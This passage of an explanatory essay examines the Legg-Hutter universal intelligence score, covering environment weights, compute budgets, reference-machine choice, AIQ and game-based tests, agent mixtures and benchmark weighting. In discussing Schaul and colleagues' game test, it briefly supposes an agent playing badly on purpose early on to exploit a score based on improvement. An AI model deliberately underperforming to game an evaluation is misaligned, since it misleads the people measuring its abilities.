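| 1 | 1/2 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 1/4 | 1 | 0 |
| 3 | 1/8 | 0 | 1 |
| 4 | 1/8 | 0 | 1 |
| Score | | 0.25 | 0.25 |

A and B have the same score but no abilities in common. A's score would rise to 0.375 if it also mastered environment 3, or to 0.75 if it mastered environment 1 instead. Partial improvement also counts, so learning to earn a fifth of the reward in environment 1 would add 0.1 to A's score. Writing better code on a familiar task therefore raises the score if the environment gives more reward for better code, whether an author would call the improvement capability or efficiency.

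A system's score can still rise without a gain in effectiveness. When A masters environment 3, its score rises, but B could already do that task, so no system has done anything new. The score can also fall when effectiveness improves. Suppose A's successor is the first system to earn anything in environment 1, where it gets a tenth of the reward, but it can no longer do environment 2. Its score is 0.05, a fifth of A's. Finding gains in effectiveness requires comparing a system's results in each environment with those of every earlier system.

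The weights also determine how much a new ability adds to the score. By Legg and Hutter's reasoning, Deep Blue would score very low, because chess is only one environment and not among the simplest. They rank it below a simple agent that records which actions have brought rewards after each observation, then picks the best action 90% of the time and a random one otherwise. That agent would gain a little in a huge number of environments.

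Small additions to the simple agent raise its score further. If it remembers its last two actions, it can learn to alternate between "up" and "down" when the environment rewards alternation. If it also plans two steps ahead, it can do well in a game about a playground slide. Resting at the bottom gives a small reward each round and climbing gives none, but sliding down gives 16 times the resting reward for that round. An agent that considers only the next reward will stay at the bottom, except when it climbs by chance.

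*Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019) objects that the score favours agents that do well in simple environments. Almost all environments have a complexity above 100 bits, but the score depends almost entirely on performance in the simpler ones. Fully mastering a single 100-bit environment adds less than 10^(−30) to the score. The cut-off of 100 bits depends on the reference machine, but on any machine a finite number of environments carry nearly all the weight.

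This makes the score an odd measure of recent progress. *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* praises it for registering small improvements, which a pass-or-fail test such as Turing's cannot do. But a realistic software project takes far more than 100 bits to describe, so the ability to complete one would add almost nothing to the score by itself. It would raise the score noticeably only if it came from a better general method of learning, which would also help in simpler environments.

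Legg and Hutter are unsure how well people would score. The human brain is specialised for information from human senses, and they suggest that some machine-learning algorithms might score nearly as well as people. Genewein and colleagues define human-level AI by how people perform on most cognitive tasks, so the literal Legg-Hutter score might place human-level AI at a different point than they do.

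### When an agent needs less compute

Suppose a programmer rewrites agent A so that it takes the same actions with a tenth of the compute. Its value in every environment stays the same, so its score is still 0.25. Schaul, Togelius and Schmidhuber (2011), in *Measuring Intelligence through Games*, point out that any two agents that act identically get the same score, even if one needs so much compute that it would never act in practice.

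Legg and Hutter deliberately left compute out of their definition of intelligence because they consider a resource limit there "either superfluous, or wrong". It is superfluous if limits are unavoidable, since every real agent would be subject to them anyway. It is wrong if they are avoidable, because someone might discover a vastly more powerful way of computing, and it would be odd to deny that the resulting machines were intelligent. They also argue that we wouldn't call a rat with human-level abilities more intelligent than a person because its brain was smaller. They would even accept an absurdly large table of precomputed answers as intelligent if it worked in enough environments.

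Legg and Hutter describe the "efficiency of intelligence", the amount of intelligence per unit of computing resources, as a key goal of AI research, but they treat it as a separate quantity. Genewein and colleagues depart from the 2007 paper by including efficiency gains in the same score.

Other researchers treat limited resources as central to intelligence. Legg and Hutter quote the inventor Ray Kurzweil, who defines intelligence as the best use of limited resources, including time, to achieve goals. *A General Theory of Intelligence* makes insufficient knowledge and resources a defining feature, and traces objections like Legg and Hutter's to the view that intelligence means optimisation. Someone who only wants to measure progress has to decide whether using less compute should change the result, but doesn't have to settle this dispute.

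Efficiency can affect the Legg-Hutter score if every agent has the same compute budget. Suppose agent A stops after 100 units of compute in each environment. It needs 100 units to master environment 2 and would need 600 to master environment 3. It could not master environments 1 and 4 with any amount of compute. If A becomes ten times as efficient, it needs 10 units for environment 2 and 60 for environment 3. The table shows its score under three budgets.

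| Compute allowed in each environment | A before the saving | A after the saving |
|---|---|---|
| 10 units | 0 | 0.25 |
| 100 units | 0.25 | 0.375 |
| 1,000 units | 0.375 | 0.375 |

With a budget of 100, the score rises to 0.375 because environment 3 is now within A's budget. A fivefold efficiency gain would not have changed the score, since environment 3 would still have required 120 units. A budget of 1,000 was already enough for everything A can do, so even the tenfold gain leaves its score unchanged.

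Each column of the table is a performance-cost curve that uses the Legg-Hutter score instead of a benchmark result. A score at one fixed budget shows what Pilz and colleagues call the performance effect of a saving, but not the access effect, so it would miss most of the importance of a saving like GPT-5.2 Pro's on ARC-AGI-1.

Genewein and colleagues partly connect efficiency to the score by saying that the score rises smoothly with compute "given ideal algorithms". A saving frees compute, which an ideal algorithm would turn into a higher score. The jumps in the table would largely disappear with infinitely many environments and partial rewards. But the increase in score could be tiny. Some algorithms approach AIXI as they receive more compute, and Genewein and colleagues note that the brute-force versions need very rapidly growing amounts to improve steadily. If each equal step up in score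 took ten times as much compute as the last, a tenfold saving would add only one step.

The unit of the budget determines which improvements can raise the score. If testers limit the number of operations, only better algorithms can raise it. If they limit the time, faster chips can too, and if they limit the cost, so can lower prices. Schaul and colleagues prefer a measure that doesn't depend on the hardware, such as the number of processor instructions.

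Another option is to let the environment carry on while the agent is thinking. In Legg and Hutter's framework the environment waits for each action, so a slow agent loses nothing. Schaul and colleagues suggest treating the agent as having passed its turn until it decides. A slow agent would then lose games that a faster one would win, and efficiency would affect the score through the rewards. The penalty would vary with the task, since an hour's thought matters much less in a mathematical proof than in traffic.

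### Measures that include resources

Goertzel (2010), in *Toward a Formal Characterization of Real-World General Intelligence*, proposes two measures inspired by Legg and Hutter's. Pragmatic general intelligence is an agent's ability to achieve goals, with goals and environments given weights. These weights can reflect the goals and environments that people and practical AI systems face. Efficient pragmatic general intelligence adjusts this for the computing resources the agent uses.

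The simplest such adjustment is to divide the score by the compute. If we count only the compute A spends on environment 2, A's score per unit of compute rises tenfold after the saving, from 0.0025 to 0.025. The ratio reflects this full gain whatever the budget.

Schaul and colleagues call weighting performance by resources "seriously flawed", because an agent could exploit it by acting randomly and very fast. Suppose a random agent scores 0.01 by luck and uses only 0.1 units of compute. Its result is 0.1 per unit, four times as good as the improved A's, even though it has mastered nothing. Any measure that divides performance by resources has this problem unless it sets a minimum performance. Published estimates of AI prices set this minimum by fixing a benchmark score before comparing prices.

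Schaul and colleagues prefer a time limit, and they score an agent by its average reward per attempt so that it gains nothing from rushing through thousands of bad attempts. To avoid relying on a single limit, they suggest giving half of the tests a basic amount of time, a quarter twice as much, an eighth four times as much, and so on. A similar average for agent A might give the 10-unit budget a weight of 1/2 and the other two budgets 1/4 each. A's score would then double from about 0.16 to 0.31 after the saving. This average reflects both the smaller budget A now needs for environment 2 and A's new ability under the 100-unit budget, though its value depends on the weights.

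Speed-based measures of complexity may look like another solution, but they address a different problem. Schaul and colleagues replace Kolmogorov complexity with

K(μ) = l(μ) + log τ(μ)

where l(μ) is the length of the environment's program and τ(μ) is the time it takes to run. With logarithms to base 2, a doubling of the running time counts as much as one extra bit of length. An environment with a 20-bit program that runs for 1,024 steps has a complexity of 30, so its weight is 1/1,024 of what the program's length alone would give it.

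Legg and Hutter also suggest measures of this kind, because a computer can calculate them and because a short program that runs for a very long time isn't simple in any ordinary sense. But these measures count the environment's running time, not the agent's, so Agent A's score would stay the same after its tenfold saving. The change affects which tasks matter most, and the agent's own compute needs a separate limit.

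*Watts-Per-Intelligence* (Perrier, 2025) measures the electrical power a system uses per unit of intelligence. It replaces the infinite Legg-Hutter sum with a finite list of tasks, weights each task by difficulty, and scores performance on each from 0 to 1. Watts-per-intelligence is the system's power consumption divided by the weighted total of these scores, so lower is better. Agent A would use 400 watts per unit of score if it ran on 100 watts, and 40 if it ran on 10.

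Perrier also derives a minimum for this figure. According to Landauer's principle in physics, erasing one bit of information releases at least a certain amount of heat, about 3 × 10^(−21) joules at room temperature. If intelligence can't exceed a fixed multiple α of the number of irreversible operations (those that destroy information), then

watts-per-intelligence ≥ cF/(ατ)

where c is the minimum energy per erased bit, τ is the running time, and F is the factor by which real hardware exceeds the minimum. Better hardware lowers F, and better algorithms raise α. Perrier expects the same neural network to need the most power on an ordinary processor, less on a graphics processor, and less still on a chip modelled on neurons.

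The bound depends on the assumed link between intelligence and irreversible operations. Perrier justifies the link by arguing that planning involves merging or overwriting possible futures, but he acknowledges that it is unclear how widely the approach applies. Legg and Hutter would accept their giant table of answers as intelligent, even though it would do no planning when it answered. The ratio doesn't need this assumption, but like any efficiency ratio, it can favor a weak agent that uses few resources. A random agent that scored 0.01 on a tenth of a watt would need only 10 watts per unit of score, and would appear four times as efficient as the improved A.

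For tracking progress, a score at each of several resource budgets is more useful than a single ratio of performance to resource use. The scores show what a system can do and the resources it needs to do it. A ratio can improve because performance rose, because resource use fell, or because both fell but resource use fell faster.

### The learner and the trained model

The Legg-Hutter score leaves out compute, but it does reward learning from less experience. Suppose an environment gives a reward for the right action only, and the reward is 1/2 in round one, 1/4 in round two, 1/8 in round three, and so on. An agent that finds the right action after one wrong guess can get a total of 1/2, while an agent that needs two wrong guesses can get 1/4. Both eventually learn the right action, but the faster learner gets twice the reward. Legg and Hutter call agents that learn from less experience "data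 efficient".

Mistakes made while learning count against an agent, so its score depends on when scoring starts. AIXI starts with no experience of its environment, whereas a language model such as GPT-6 Astra is tested after training on an enormous amount of text. Genewein and colleagues therefore say that AIXI should be compared with the model's design and training algorithm, judged by average reward over a lifetime of learning. To compare AIXI with the trained model, one would first have to give AIXI the same training data.

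A trained model still has its own Legg-Hutter score, because Legg and Hutter's definition covers anything that responds to a history with an action, even a person pressing buttons. But the model's score and the score of the learner that produced it measure different things, so one can improve without the other.

In Patel and Han's small models, better training text accounted for more of the progress than better recipes did. Better text improves the trained model but not the learning algorithm, which would learn just as well as before in a new environment. If the Legg-Hutter score measures the learning algorithm rather than the trained model, much of the progress that Patel and Han measured doesn't count.

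Nearly all the benchmark results behind current estimates of AI progress describe trained models. ARC-AGI-3 comes closer to testing learning, because its games are unfamiliar and extra actions lower a model's score. But the model has already been trained, and what it learns in one game need not help it in the next. Genewein and colleagues list continual learning, the ability to keep learning after training, among the practical limitations of today's models. An evaluation over a whole lifetime would expose that weakness in a way that separate questions would not.

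AIXI's advantage also depends on how broad the set of tasks is. Genewein and colleagues accept that a more specialised system, such as a large language model, may do better than AIXI on a particular benchmark. But AIXI must eventually overtake it as the set grows towards all computable tasks, as long as both have had the same training data. Legg and Hutter (2006) had similarly pointed out in *A Formal Measure of Machine Intelligence* that an intelligent agent may not be the best in any specific environment, especially before it has had time to learn.

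### Using the score without calculating it

Genewein and colleagues use the score to reason about what happens as the range of tasks widens, rather than applying it literally. For readers who find "all computable tasks" too broad, they suggest a narrower set, such as tasks that interest people now or will in the future. One could exclude all other tasks, though that would invalidate many of the mathematical guarantees about AIXI, or keep every task and give more weight to those that matter to people.

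The choice of weights can change what counts as progress. Suppose people care only about environments 3 and 4 of the four-environment world, and care about them equally. Agent A would then score 0 and agent B would score 1, the maximum. If B were A's successor, this would count as progress under the new weights but not under the original ones. Genewein and colleagues acknowledge the criticism that average performance over all computable worlds may be the wrong measure for AI that is useful in ours.

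Their argument requires only a continuum on which human-level AI, superintelligence and AIXI come in that order, with a large gap between the first two. They set no numerical thresholds. A claim about the speed of progress would also require scores for real systems at different dates, a fixed set of weights, a fixed compute budget, and a decision about whether the score belonged to the trained model or to the learner.

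## Estimating the Legg-Hutter score and choosing its reference machine

Nobody can calculate the exact Legg-Hutter score of a real system, so a tester would have to estimate it. The estimate would depend on the reference machine, the computer on which the tester measures the length of each environment's program. Changing the machine can reverse the ranking of two agents even though neither has improved.

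### Why nobody can compute the score

An environment's weight depends on its Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces it. We can't always find that program by running all possible programs, shortest first, because some never finish and no general method can identify all of them in advance (the halting problem). Suppose a 500-bit program produces the environment while a 300-bit program is still running after a year. The shorter program may be about to produce the same environment, or it may run forever, so we can't tell whether the complexity is 500 bits.

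A cleverer search wouldn't help, because no program can calculate the complexity of every string of bits. Suppose one could. A second program could use it to go through all strings in order and print the first one with a complexity above a million bits. The second program might be only 10,000 bits long, since it would need little more than the first program and a loop. But then a 10,000-bit program would have printed a string that takes more than a million bits to produce, which is a contradiction. If the first program were much longer, a higher threshold would lead to the same contradiction.

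Testers can still approximate the score. The length of any program that produces an environment is an upper limit on the environment's complexity, and therefore gives a lower limit on its weight. A longer search may find shorter programs and bring the estimate closer to the true weight, though testers never learn how close it is. They can also ignore the most complex environments, which carry almost no weight.

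### How the machine changes the ranking

In the world with four environments, agents A and B both scored 0.25. Each extra bit in an environment's shortest program halves its weight, so the environments would have the weights in that example if their shortest programs were 0, 10, 110 and 111. Another machine could equally run environment 3 when it reads 0 and environment 1 when it reads 110. The table shows the effect of two such swaps.

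| Reference machine | Weights of environments 1 to 4 | Score of A | Score of B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1/2, 1/4, 1/8, 1/8 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Programs for 1 and 3 exchanged | 1/8, 1/4, 1/2, 1/8 | 0.25 | 0.625 |
| Programs for 1 and 2 exchanged | 1/4, 1/2, 1/8, 1/8 | 0.5 | 0.25 |

B wins on the second machine and A wins on the third, although both agents do exactly what they did before.

The full score has the same problem. Hibbard (2008), in *Distribution of Environments in Formal Measures of Intelligence*, proves that for any computable environment there is a universal machine that gives it a weight of 1/2 and gives all the others combined almost none. He starts with an ordinary universal machine, makes the one-bit program "1" run the chosen environment, and requires every other program to begin with a long row of zeros. With 20 zeros, the other environments have a total weight of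 less than a millionth. The new machine is still universal because it can run everything the old one could.

If the chosen environment is chess with a reward for winning, an agent's score on this machine is almost exactly half its result at chess. Deep Blue would then score much higher than the simple learning agent that Legg and Hutter rank above it.

Leike and Hutter go further in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, showing that even AIXI can score close to zero if the score uses a different machine from AIXI's own. They assume that rewards lie between 0 and 1, that the agent has a finite number of possible actions and observations, that later rewards count for less so that the total stays finite, and that every computable environment has some weight. They construct an environment in which AIXI's first action ends all reward forever and any other first action earns the full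 reward forever. If this environment has 99% of the weight, AIXI scores at most 0.01, while any agent that starts with a different action scores at least 0.99.

Conversely, any agent that a computer can run, even one that does nothing, scores as close to the maximum as we like on some reference machine. Leike and Hutter show this with what they call a dogmatic prior. It gives about half the weight or more to an environment that behaves normally while the agent follows a particular policy, but gives no further reward once the agent deviates. On a machine with this prior, following the policy is the best choice unless its expected reward is almost zero.

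An AIXI built on a dogmatic reference machine would therefore follow the prescribed policy. If that policy predicts only every third bit correctly, this AIXI will get a third of the bits right, while a random guesser gets half. Because AIXI's behaviour depends on its reference machine, it isn't a single fixed end point for machine intelligence.

Leike and Hutter prove that, when all computable environments count, no agent does at least as well as another in every environment and better in at least one. Such an agent would score higher on every reference machine. For a situation in which two agents choose different actions, they construct an environment that leads to this situation and then rewards one choice forever and the other never. So for any two agents that act without randomness and differ while there is still reward to win, the first scores higher on some machine and the second on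 another. In principle, GPT-4 would score higher than GPT-6 Astra on some machine.

These proofs show that absurd rankings are possible, but do not show that they are likely on a sensible reference machine. GPT-4 would beat Astra only if a contrived environment had enormous weight. To rule out such cases, we need a reason to prefer some reference machines to others.

### Why a constant difference still matters

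The usual reply is that any universal machine can imitate any other using an interpreter, a program that translates between them. The interpreter has a fixed length, so switching machines changes every complexity by at most a constant number of bits. Genewein and colleagues note that researchers often consider the choice of machine irrelevant in the limit for this reason, but they accept that it may matter in practice.

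The reply works well for very large objects, because a 1,000-bit interpreter makes little difference to the complexity of something that takes a billion bits to describe. It also works for prediction. If a predictor based on these weights continues a computable sequence, switching machines adds at most a fixed number of mistakes, even if the sequence never ends.

It works less well for the score, because the complexity is an exponent in each weight. If the complexities on two machines differ by at most c bits, an agent's scores on them satisfy

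2^(−c) Υ₁(π) ≤ Υ₂(π) ≤ 2^c Υ₁(π)

Changing the reference machine can raise one agent's score by a factor of 2^c and lower another's by the same factor. The agent that leads on the first machine is therefore certain to lead on the second only if its score is more than 2^(2c) times the other's. If c is ten bits, that factor is about a million. Interpreters are usually much longer than ten bits, so if two agents score 0.3 and 0.6 on one machine, the bound doesn't determine which would score higher on another. In the four-environment world, A and B were tied, but changing the lengths of two programs by two bits each made B's score two and a half times A's.

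Acting also differs from predicting because a predictor sees the correct answer even after a wrong guess, while an agent sees only the consequences of the action it took. If the agent's initial assumptions make a safe action look disastrous, it may never try that action and so never learn that it is safe. Leike and Hutter say that extra exploration can reduce this problem, but one agent designed to explore enough has to take actions that, by its own estimate, are very likely to be extremely harmful or dangerous.

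Letting the agent practise first partly addresses the score's dependence on the reference machine. In *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, Shane Legg and Joel Veness argue that a very powerful agent such as AIXI would score highly on any machine if it could train on sample environments before the test, because it could learn which environments the machine favours. They still consider the choice of machine important for more limited agents, including every real one.

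### Looking for a suitable machine

If one machine were naturally simpler than the rest, researchers could use it for every comparison. According to Leike and Hutter, the physicist Markus Müller tried to find such machines by imagining a process that moves from one machine to another and is more likely to make a move when the interpreter is shorter. The machines it visited most often would be the natural ones if the process settled into a stable pattern, but Müller found that no stable pattern exists.

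A simpler rule would be to allow only machines with short interpreters to and from some standard machine. But someone would still have to choose the standard, and the rule might not exclude the worst cases. If a dogmatic machine makes AIXI follow a prescribed policy whenever that policy's expected reward exceeds a thousandth of the maximum, it can run the standard machine's programs with only ten extra bits. The interpreter that runs the dogmatic machine's programs on the standard machine need not be much longer than a description of the standard machine, if the prescribed policy is as simple as doing nothing.

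Giving every environment the same weight can make the score useless, even though it might seem more neutral. Hibbard proves this for environments with a finite number of states that never return to a state they have left. If all such environments of a given size have the same weight, every agent gets the same score. For each environment that gives a reward of 1 for an action, an otherwise identical one gives 0, and the agent can't tell from what it has seen so far which of the two it is in. If 0 and 1 are the only rewards, every agent scores 0.5. A useful score therefore has to give more weight to environments in which the past helps predict the future.

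Hibbard suggests writing the environments in an ordinary programming language with numerical operations. Short programs in such a language would often respond to similar actions in similar ways, as many physical systems do, so an agent could learn from similar cases. He also proposes a minimum program length, to prevent a few very simple environments from dominating the score, and a maximum, to keep the number of environments finite.

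If the programs that define environments have a maximum length, complex environments could count for more than simple ones. This isn't possible with infinitely many environments, because the weights have to shrink towards zero as complexity grows. Hibbard thinks giving complex environments more weight may be more sensible. A short program is preferable as an explanation, but in an intelligence test the programs are the questions, and longer ones tend to be harder.

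Even an ordinary programming language favours some abilities over others. Legg and Veness point out that a machine resembling Lisp, which is built around lists, would give more weight to environments that lists describe compactly, while one resembling Prolog would favour environments with logical rules. A machine with three-dimensional space and basic physics built in might represent the real world better, but would be much harder to build.

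Another defence is to count mainly the tasks that matter to people. Genewein and colleagues observe that one could do this by changing the reference machine so that these tasks have shorter programs and therefore more weight, while the others keep a little. A finite list of equally weighted tasks would need no reference machine. But someone would have to choose the list and decide where one task ends and the next begins, as the designers of ordinary benchmarks do. The score would reflect their judgment as well as the agent's ability.

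### The Algorithmic Intelligence Quotient

Legg and Veness turned the definition into a working test, the Algorithmic Intelligence Quotient (AIQ). They generate programs at random, so they don't have to calculate complexity. If a computer chooses each bit with a coin toss, shorter programs come up more often and so automatically get more weight. An agent's average reward over many of these programs is an estimate of its score.

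Legg and Veness's reference machine uses BF, a minimal programming language with eight instructions, plus a ninth that writes a random symbol. In each cycle, a BF program reads the agent's actions and writes a reward and an observation. Legg and Veness discard programs that have no read instruction or no write instruction, and those that need more than 1,000 steps in a cycle. They run each remaining program twice, reversing the rewards the second time, so that an agent acting at random scores zero. The table compares AIQ with the original definition.

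| Feature | Legg-Hutter score | AIQ |
|---|---|---|
| Environments | All computable ones whose total reward is at most 1 | Random BF programs within the step limit |
| Programs that determine an environment's weight | The shortest one | All that produce it |
| Rewards | Between 0 and 1 | Between −100 and 100 |
| Length of a trial | Unlimited | A fixed number of cycles |
| Result | Exact weighted sum | Average over a finite sample |

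Counting every program instead of only the shortest changes little, because the shortest still has the largest effect. It also saves a great deal of computation. An earlier test, the C-test, had to run over two trillion programs to calculate the complexity of one 15-symbol program. The fixed length of the trials matters more, because it can determine whether a cautious agent or an exploratory one scores higher.

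Legg and Veness tested six agents. One acted at random, and another, Freq, recorded the average reward for each action but ignored its observations. Three used versions of Q-learning, a standard method that estimates the long-term value of each action. The sixth, MC-AIXI, is an approximation of AIXI that models its environment and plans by simulating possible futures.

In trials of 100,000 cycles, the random agent scored lowest, followed by Freq, the three Q-learning agents in order of increasing sophistication, and then MC-AIXI. Legg and Veness had expected this order. In shorter trials the other five agents kept their order, but MC-AIXI ranked lower, apparently because its more complex model takes longer to learn. MC-AIXI's score also rose consistently when it ran more simulations before each action. AIQ scores can therefore reflect the benefit of extra inference compute, although AIQ does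 not account for the amount used.

The ranking stayed much the same when Legg and Veness changed the number of symbols, swapped the order of the reward and the observation, or raised the step limit. But these are small changes to a single machine, and repeating the experiment on a very different one, such as a machine based on Lisp, would be a stronger test. Legg and Veness acknowledge that they have only one data point, though they find it encouraging that the first machine they tried gave sensible results. They also judged the results against their own expectations, so the test's results would be hardest to check for agents whose order is in dispute, which is also where the test would be most useful.

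AIQ and the original score would probably both reflect little of the recent progress in language models, because they give so much weight to simple environments. Almost 40% of AIQ's environments came from programs of ten symbols or fewer, although Legg and Veness could not understand many of the programs that reached 30 symbols.

Cost would be another obstacle. For most of their agents, Legg and Veness used 10,000 samples of 100,000 cycles each per test, or a billion actions. If a language model cost a tenth of a cent per action, one test would cost $1 million. A tester could use fewer programs and give every model the same ones, so that none benefits from an easier sample. Legg and Veness recommend using the same programs when comparing two versions of an agent.

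### Small environments and games

Other tests follow the definition less closely. The C-test uses sequences of symbols instead of environments that respond to the agent. Legg and Veness consider it incomplete as a test of intelligence because the agent never has to explore.

Javier Insa-Cabrera and others kept the interaction between agent and environment but dropped the universal machine. According to Legg and Veness, the test uses environments with only three, six or nine states and random connections between them. It measures an environment's complexity by how far gzip, an ordinary file-compression program, can shrink its description. This makes complexity easy to calculate, but the result depends on gzip and on how the testers write the description.

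People did no better than simple Q-learning on this test. Legg and Veness suspect that the environments' simple random patterns suited algorithms better than people, so the result may not mean that humans would have a modest Legg-Hutter score. *Analysis of first prototype universal intelligence tests* (2011) reports that Q-learning performed worse as the environments became more complex. A test of this kind should show such a decline, but the decline doesn't establish that the test ranks different kinds of agent correctly.

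Schaul and colleagues propose a test based on games. They define a game as a formal system of rules in which an agent's actions can affect a measurable outcome, and different outcomes have different values. The video game industry already produces many well-designed problems of this kind that people find interesting. But progress on a single game can be misleading. Researchers once expected chess programs to yield methods for solving real-world problems, and Schaul and colleagues think they largely did not.

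Testers would therefore draw games at random from a large set written in a special description language, with simpler games more likely to appear. The estimate would become more accurate as the agent played more games, so testers could stop once it was precise enough or they had run out of money. Each game would have to end after a finite number of moves. Testers could calculate a game's complexity from the length of its description and its running time, without finding the shortest description.

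The agent would have a fixed amount of time for each game and would decide how to divide it between practice and evaluation. Rewards during practice wouldn't count, so exploring couldn't lower the agent's score as it can under the original definition. Once the agent started the evaluation, it couldn't return to practice. Schaul and colleagues also considered scoring agents by how much they improve, but an agent could exploit that rule by playing badly on purpose at first.

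Under the proposal, the measure no longer covers all computable tasks, and researchers still have to choose a reference machine, because the description language serves as one. If the language has a built-in command for a board with squares, board games will have short descriptions and appear often. If it has commands for gravity and collisions, games of movement will be more common. Two laboratories that used different languages could rank the same pair of agents differently, even if both followed the procedure exactly.

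## Comparing systems with different strengths

Genewein and colleagues caution that agents with similar Legg-Hutter scores below the maximum may have very different capability profiles, for example because they specialise in mostly separate tasks. A capability profile lists a system's performance on each task or ability instead of combining the results into a total score.

The caveat covers only scores below the maximum because agents with higher scores have less room to differ. In the world with four environments, an agent scores 1 only if it masters all four, so any two agents with that score have the same profile. Two agents that each score 0.875 have each failed in one of the two environments with a weight of 1/8, so the environments they both master have a total weight of at least 0.75. Two agents that each score 0.25 may have mastered entirely different environments.

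Even an agent that maximizes the full Legg-Hutter score doesn't earn every reward. But it must always choose an action with the greatest expected reward, so two such agents can differ only where several actions are equally good.

### Combining two agents

Agents A and B both score 0.25 in the four-environment world and have no abilities in common. The table also includes two agents that combine them. One tosses a coin at the start and then acts as A or B throughout. The other sends each task to whichever agent is better at it.

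| System | Environment 1 (weight 1/2) | Environment 2 (1/4) | Environment 3 (1/8) | Environment 4 (1/8) | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| B | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.25 |
| Coin toss | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| Better agent for each task | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |

The two scores of 0.25 are not enough to predict the combined score of 0.5. If B had mastered environment 2 instead of 3 and 4, its score would be the same, but combining it with A would add nothing. Choosing the better agent also requires recognising the task, which may take several rounds if the environment looks like another one at first.

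Genewein and colleagues considered using this kind of comparison to define superintelligence. A system would qualify if it performed virtually as well alone as it did with a large group of people. By that standard, B is not obsolete next to A, because adding B doubles A's score. They chose a different definition, partly because this one is harder to meet.

In *Universal Agent Mixtures and the Geometry of Intelligence*, Alexander, Du and colleagues (2023) study the coin toss with any number of agents and any probabilities. They prove that the combined agent's score is the weighted average of its members' scores, for any measure that adds up weighted performance across environments. Mixing agents this way therefore can't produce a score above the best member's or below the worst member's.

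The proof takes some work because agents in this framework have no memory in which to store the result of a coin toss. Alexander and colleagues get round this by having the combined agent infer from its own past actions which member it is imitating. With two members that have weights w₁ and w₂, its probability of taking action y after history h is

(w₁P₁(hy) + w₂P₂(hy)) / (w₁P₁(h) + w₂P₂(h))

where P₁(h) is the probability that the first member would have taken all the actions in h, and hy is the history with y added. Suppose one member always moves left, the other always moves right, and their weights are equal. The first move is left or right with equal probability. If it is left, the second member can't have made it, so the combined agent moves left from then on. An agent that tossed a new coin every round would keep changing direction and could fail in a game that either member would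 win.

Many definitions of human-level AI require a minimum standard on every task, but a pass mark on a weighted total cannot certify exactly the agents that meet such a standard. Suppose the standard is at least half the reward in each of environments 2, 3 and 4. The coin-toss agent meets it, while A and B do not. Under any set of weights, the coin-toss agent's score is the average of A's and B's, so any pass mark too high for both A and B is also too high for the coin-toss agent.

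Alexander and colleagues prove a general version of this. If some environment ranks every member of a set of agents above all agents outside the set, or every member below them, then any mixture of members is also a member and any mixture of outsiders is also an outsider. When both mixing conditions hold, such an environment exists as long as there is some environment where no member earns the same expected reward as an outsider.

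Environments can be mixed, just as agents can. The weighted mixture of all computable environments is itself a single environment, and an agent's expected reward in it is proportional to the agent's Legg-Hutter score. The score therefore contains no more information about an agent's strengths than its average reward in this one very unusual environment.

An agent that scores higher than every slight variation of itself must act without randomness, so an agent gains nothing from an expensive random number generator. When rewards can be negative, two properties of a measure are equivalent: reversing any agent's preferences reverses the sign of its score, and every agent that would act the same if rewards and punishments were swapped scores zero. Alexander and colleagues suggest this symmetry as a desirable property when choosing a reference machine.

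### Comparing systems without weights

A system's total score can rise even when its performance in some environments falls. If A's successor masters environment 1 but can no longer do environment 2, the score doubles from 0.25 to 0.5, but anyone who relied on A for environment 2 is worse off. Using AI at work can have similarly mixed effects. *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026) cites a field experiment in which AI substantially improved management consultants' performance on some realistic tasks and worsened it on others that appeared similar.

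Sometimes we can avoid this problem by comparing systems without weights. System X dominates system Y if X does at least as well on every task and better on at least one. X's total is then at least as high as Y's whatever the weights, and higher if every task has a positive weight. If each system is better at some task, neither dominates, and either can have the higher total, depending on the weights.

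Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025) test real models in *A Definition of AGI*. They define artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that matches or exceeds the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. Their test covers ten abilities from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a model of human cognition that psychologists derived from over a century of research on mental tests. Each ability counts for 10% of the total score.

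| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8% | 9% |
| Reading and writing | 6% | 10% |
| Mathematics | 4% | 10% |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0% | 7% |
| Working memory | 2% | 4% |
| Long-term memory storage | 0% | 0% |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4% | 4% |
| Visual processing | 0% | 4% |
| Auditory processing | 0% | 6% |
| Speed | 3% | 3% |
| Total | 27% | 57% |

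GPT-5 is better on seven abilities and equal on three, so it dominates GPT-4 on this list. Someone who cares mainly about reasoning and someone who cares mainly about vision can agree that it is an improvement, even if they disagree about how large.

The result might not hold in a more detailed comparison, because each ability score is a total of narrower scores. General knowledge, for example, combines common sense, science, social science, history and culture. A model's knowledge score could rise even if it got worse in one of these five areas.

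Dominance becomes rarer as the list of tasks grows. Suppose a new model has a 90% chance of doing at least as well as its predecessor on each test, independently of the others. Its chance of doing so on every test is about 35% with ten tests, but only about 0.5% with fifty. Some failures may be due to noise, since one unlucky run can prevent a finding of dominance. Testers can ignore differences smaller than the margin of error, but they then risk missing small, real losses. Leike and Hutter proved that no agent dominates another when all computable environments count.

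### How weights change a ranking

When each system does better on some tests, their ranking depends on how much weight each test gets. In OpenAI's comparison, Astra led Claude Fable 5.1 by 12 points on Terminal-Bench Science but trailed it by 7.8 on Humanity's Last Exam. With equal weights, Astra averages 60.9% and Fable 58.8%. If Terminal-Bench Science counts for less than about 39% of the total, Fable leads.

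Adding a benchmark can have the same effect without anyone openly changing the weights. Suppose a third test measures much the same knowledge as Humanity's Last Exam, and each model gets the same score on both. Fable then leads by 60.9% to 59.7% in a simple average of the three tests, because academic questions now count for two thirds of the average instead of half.

*The Relativity of AGI* (2026) argues that no standard choice could settle such disputes. There is no canonical distribution of tasks, no agreed way to combine abilities and no fixed resource budget for comparing systems. People also differ so much in education, culture and access to tools that "human-level" does not identify a single standard.

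Even when one system dominates, the weights determine how large its lead is. Hendrycks and colleagues weight the ten abilities equally to emphasise breadth. If long-term memory storage counted for half the total and the other nine abilities shared the rest equally, GPT-4 would score 15% and GPT-5 about 32%. GPT-5 would appear much further from human level, and its lead would shrink from 30 points to 17.

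### The case for one number

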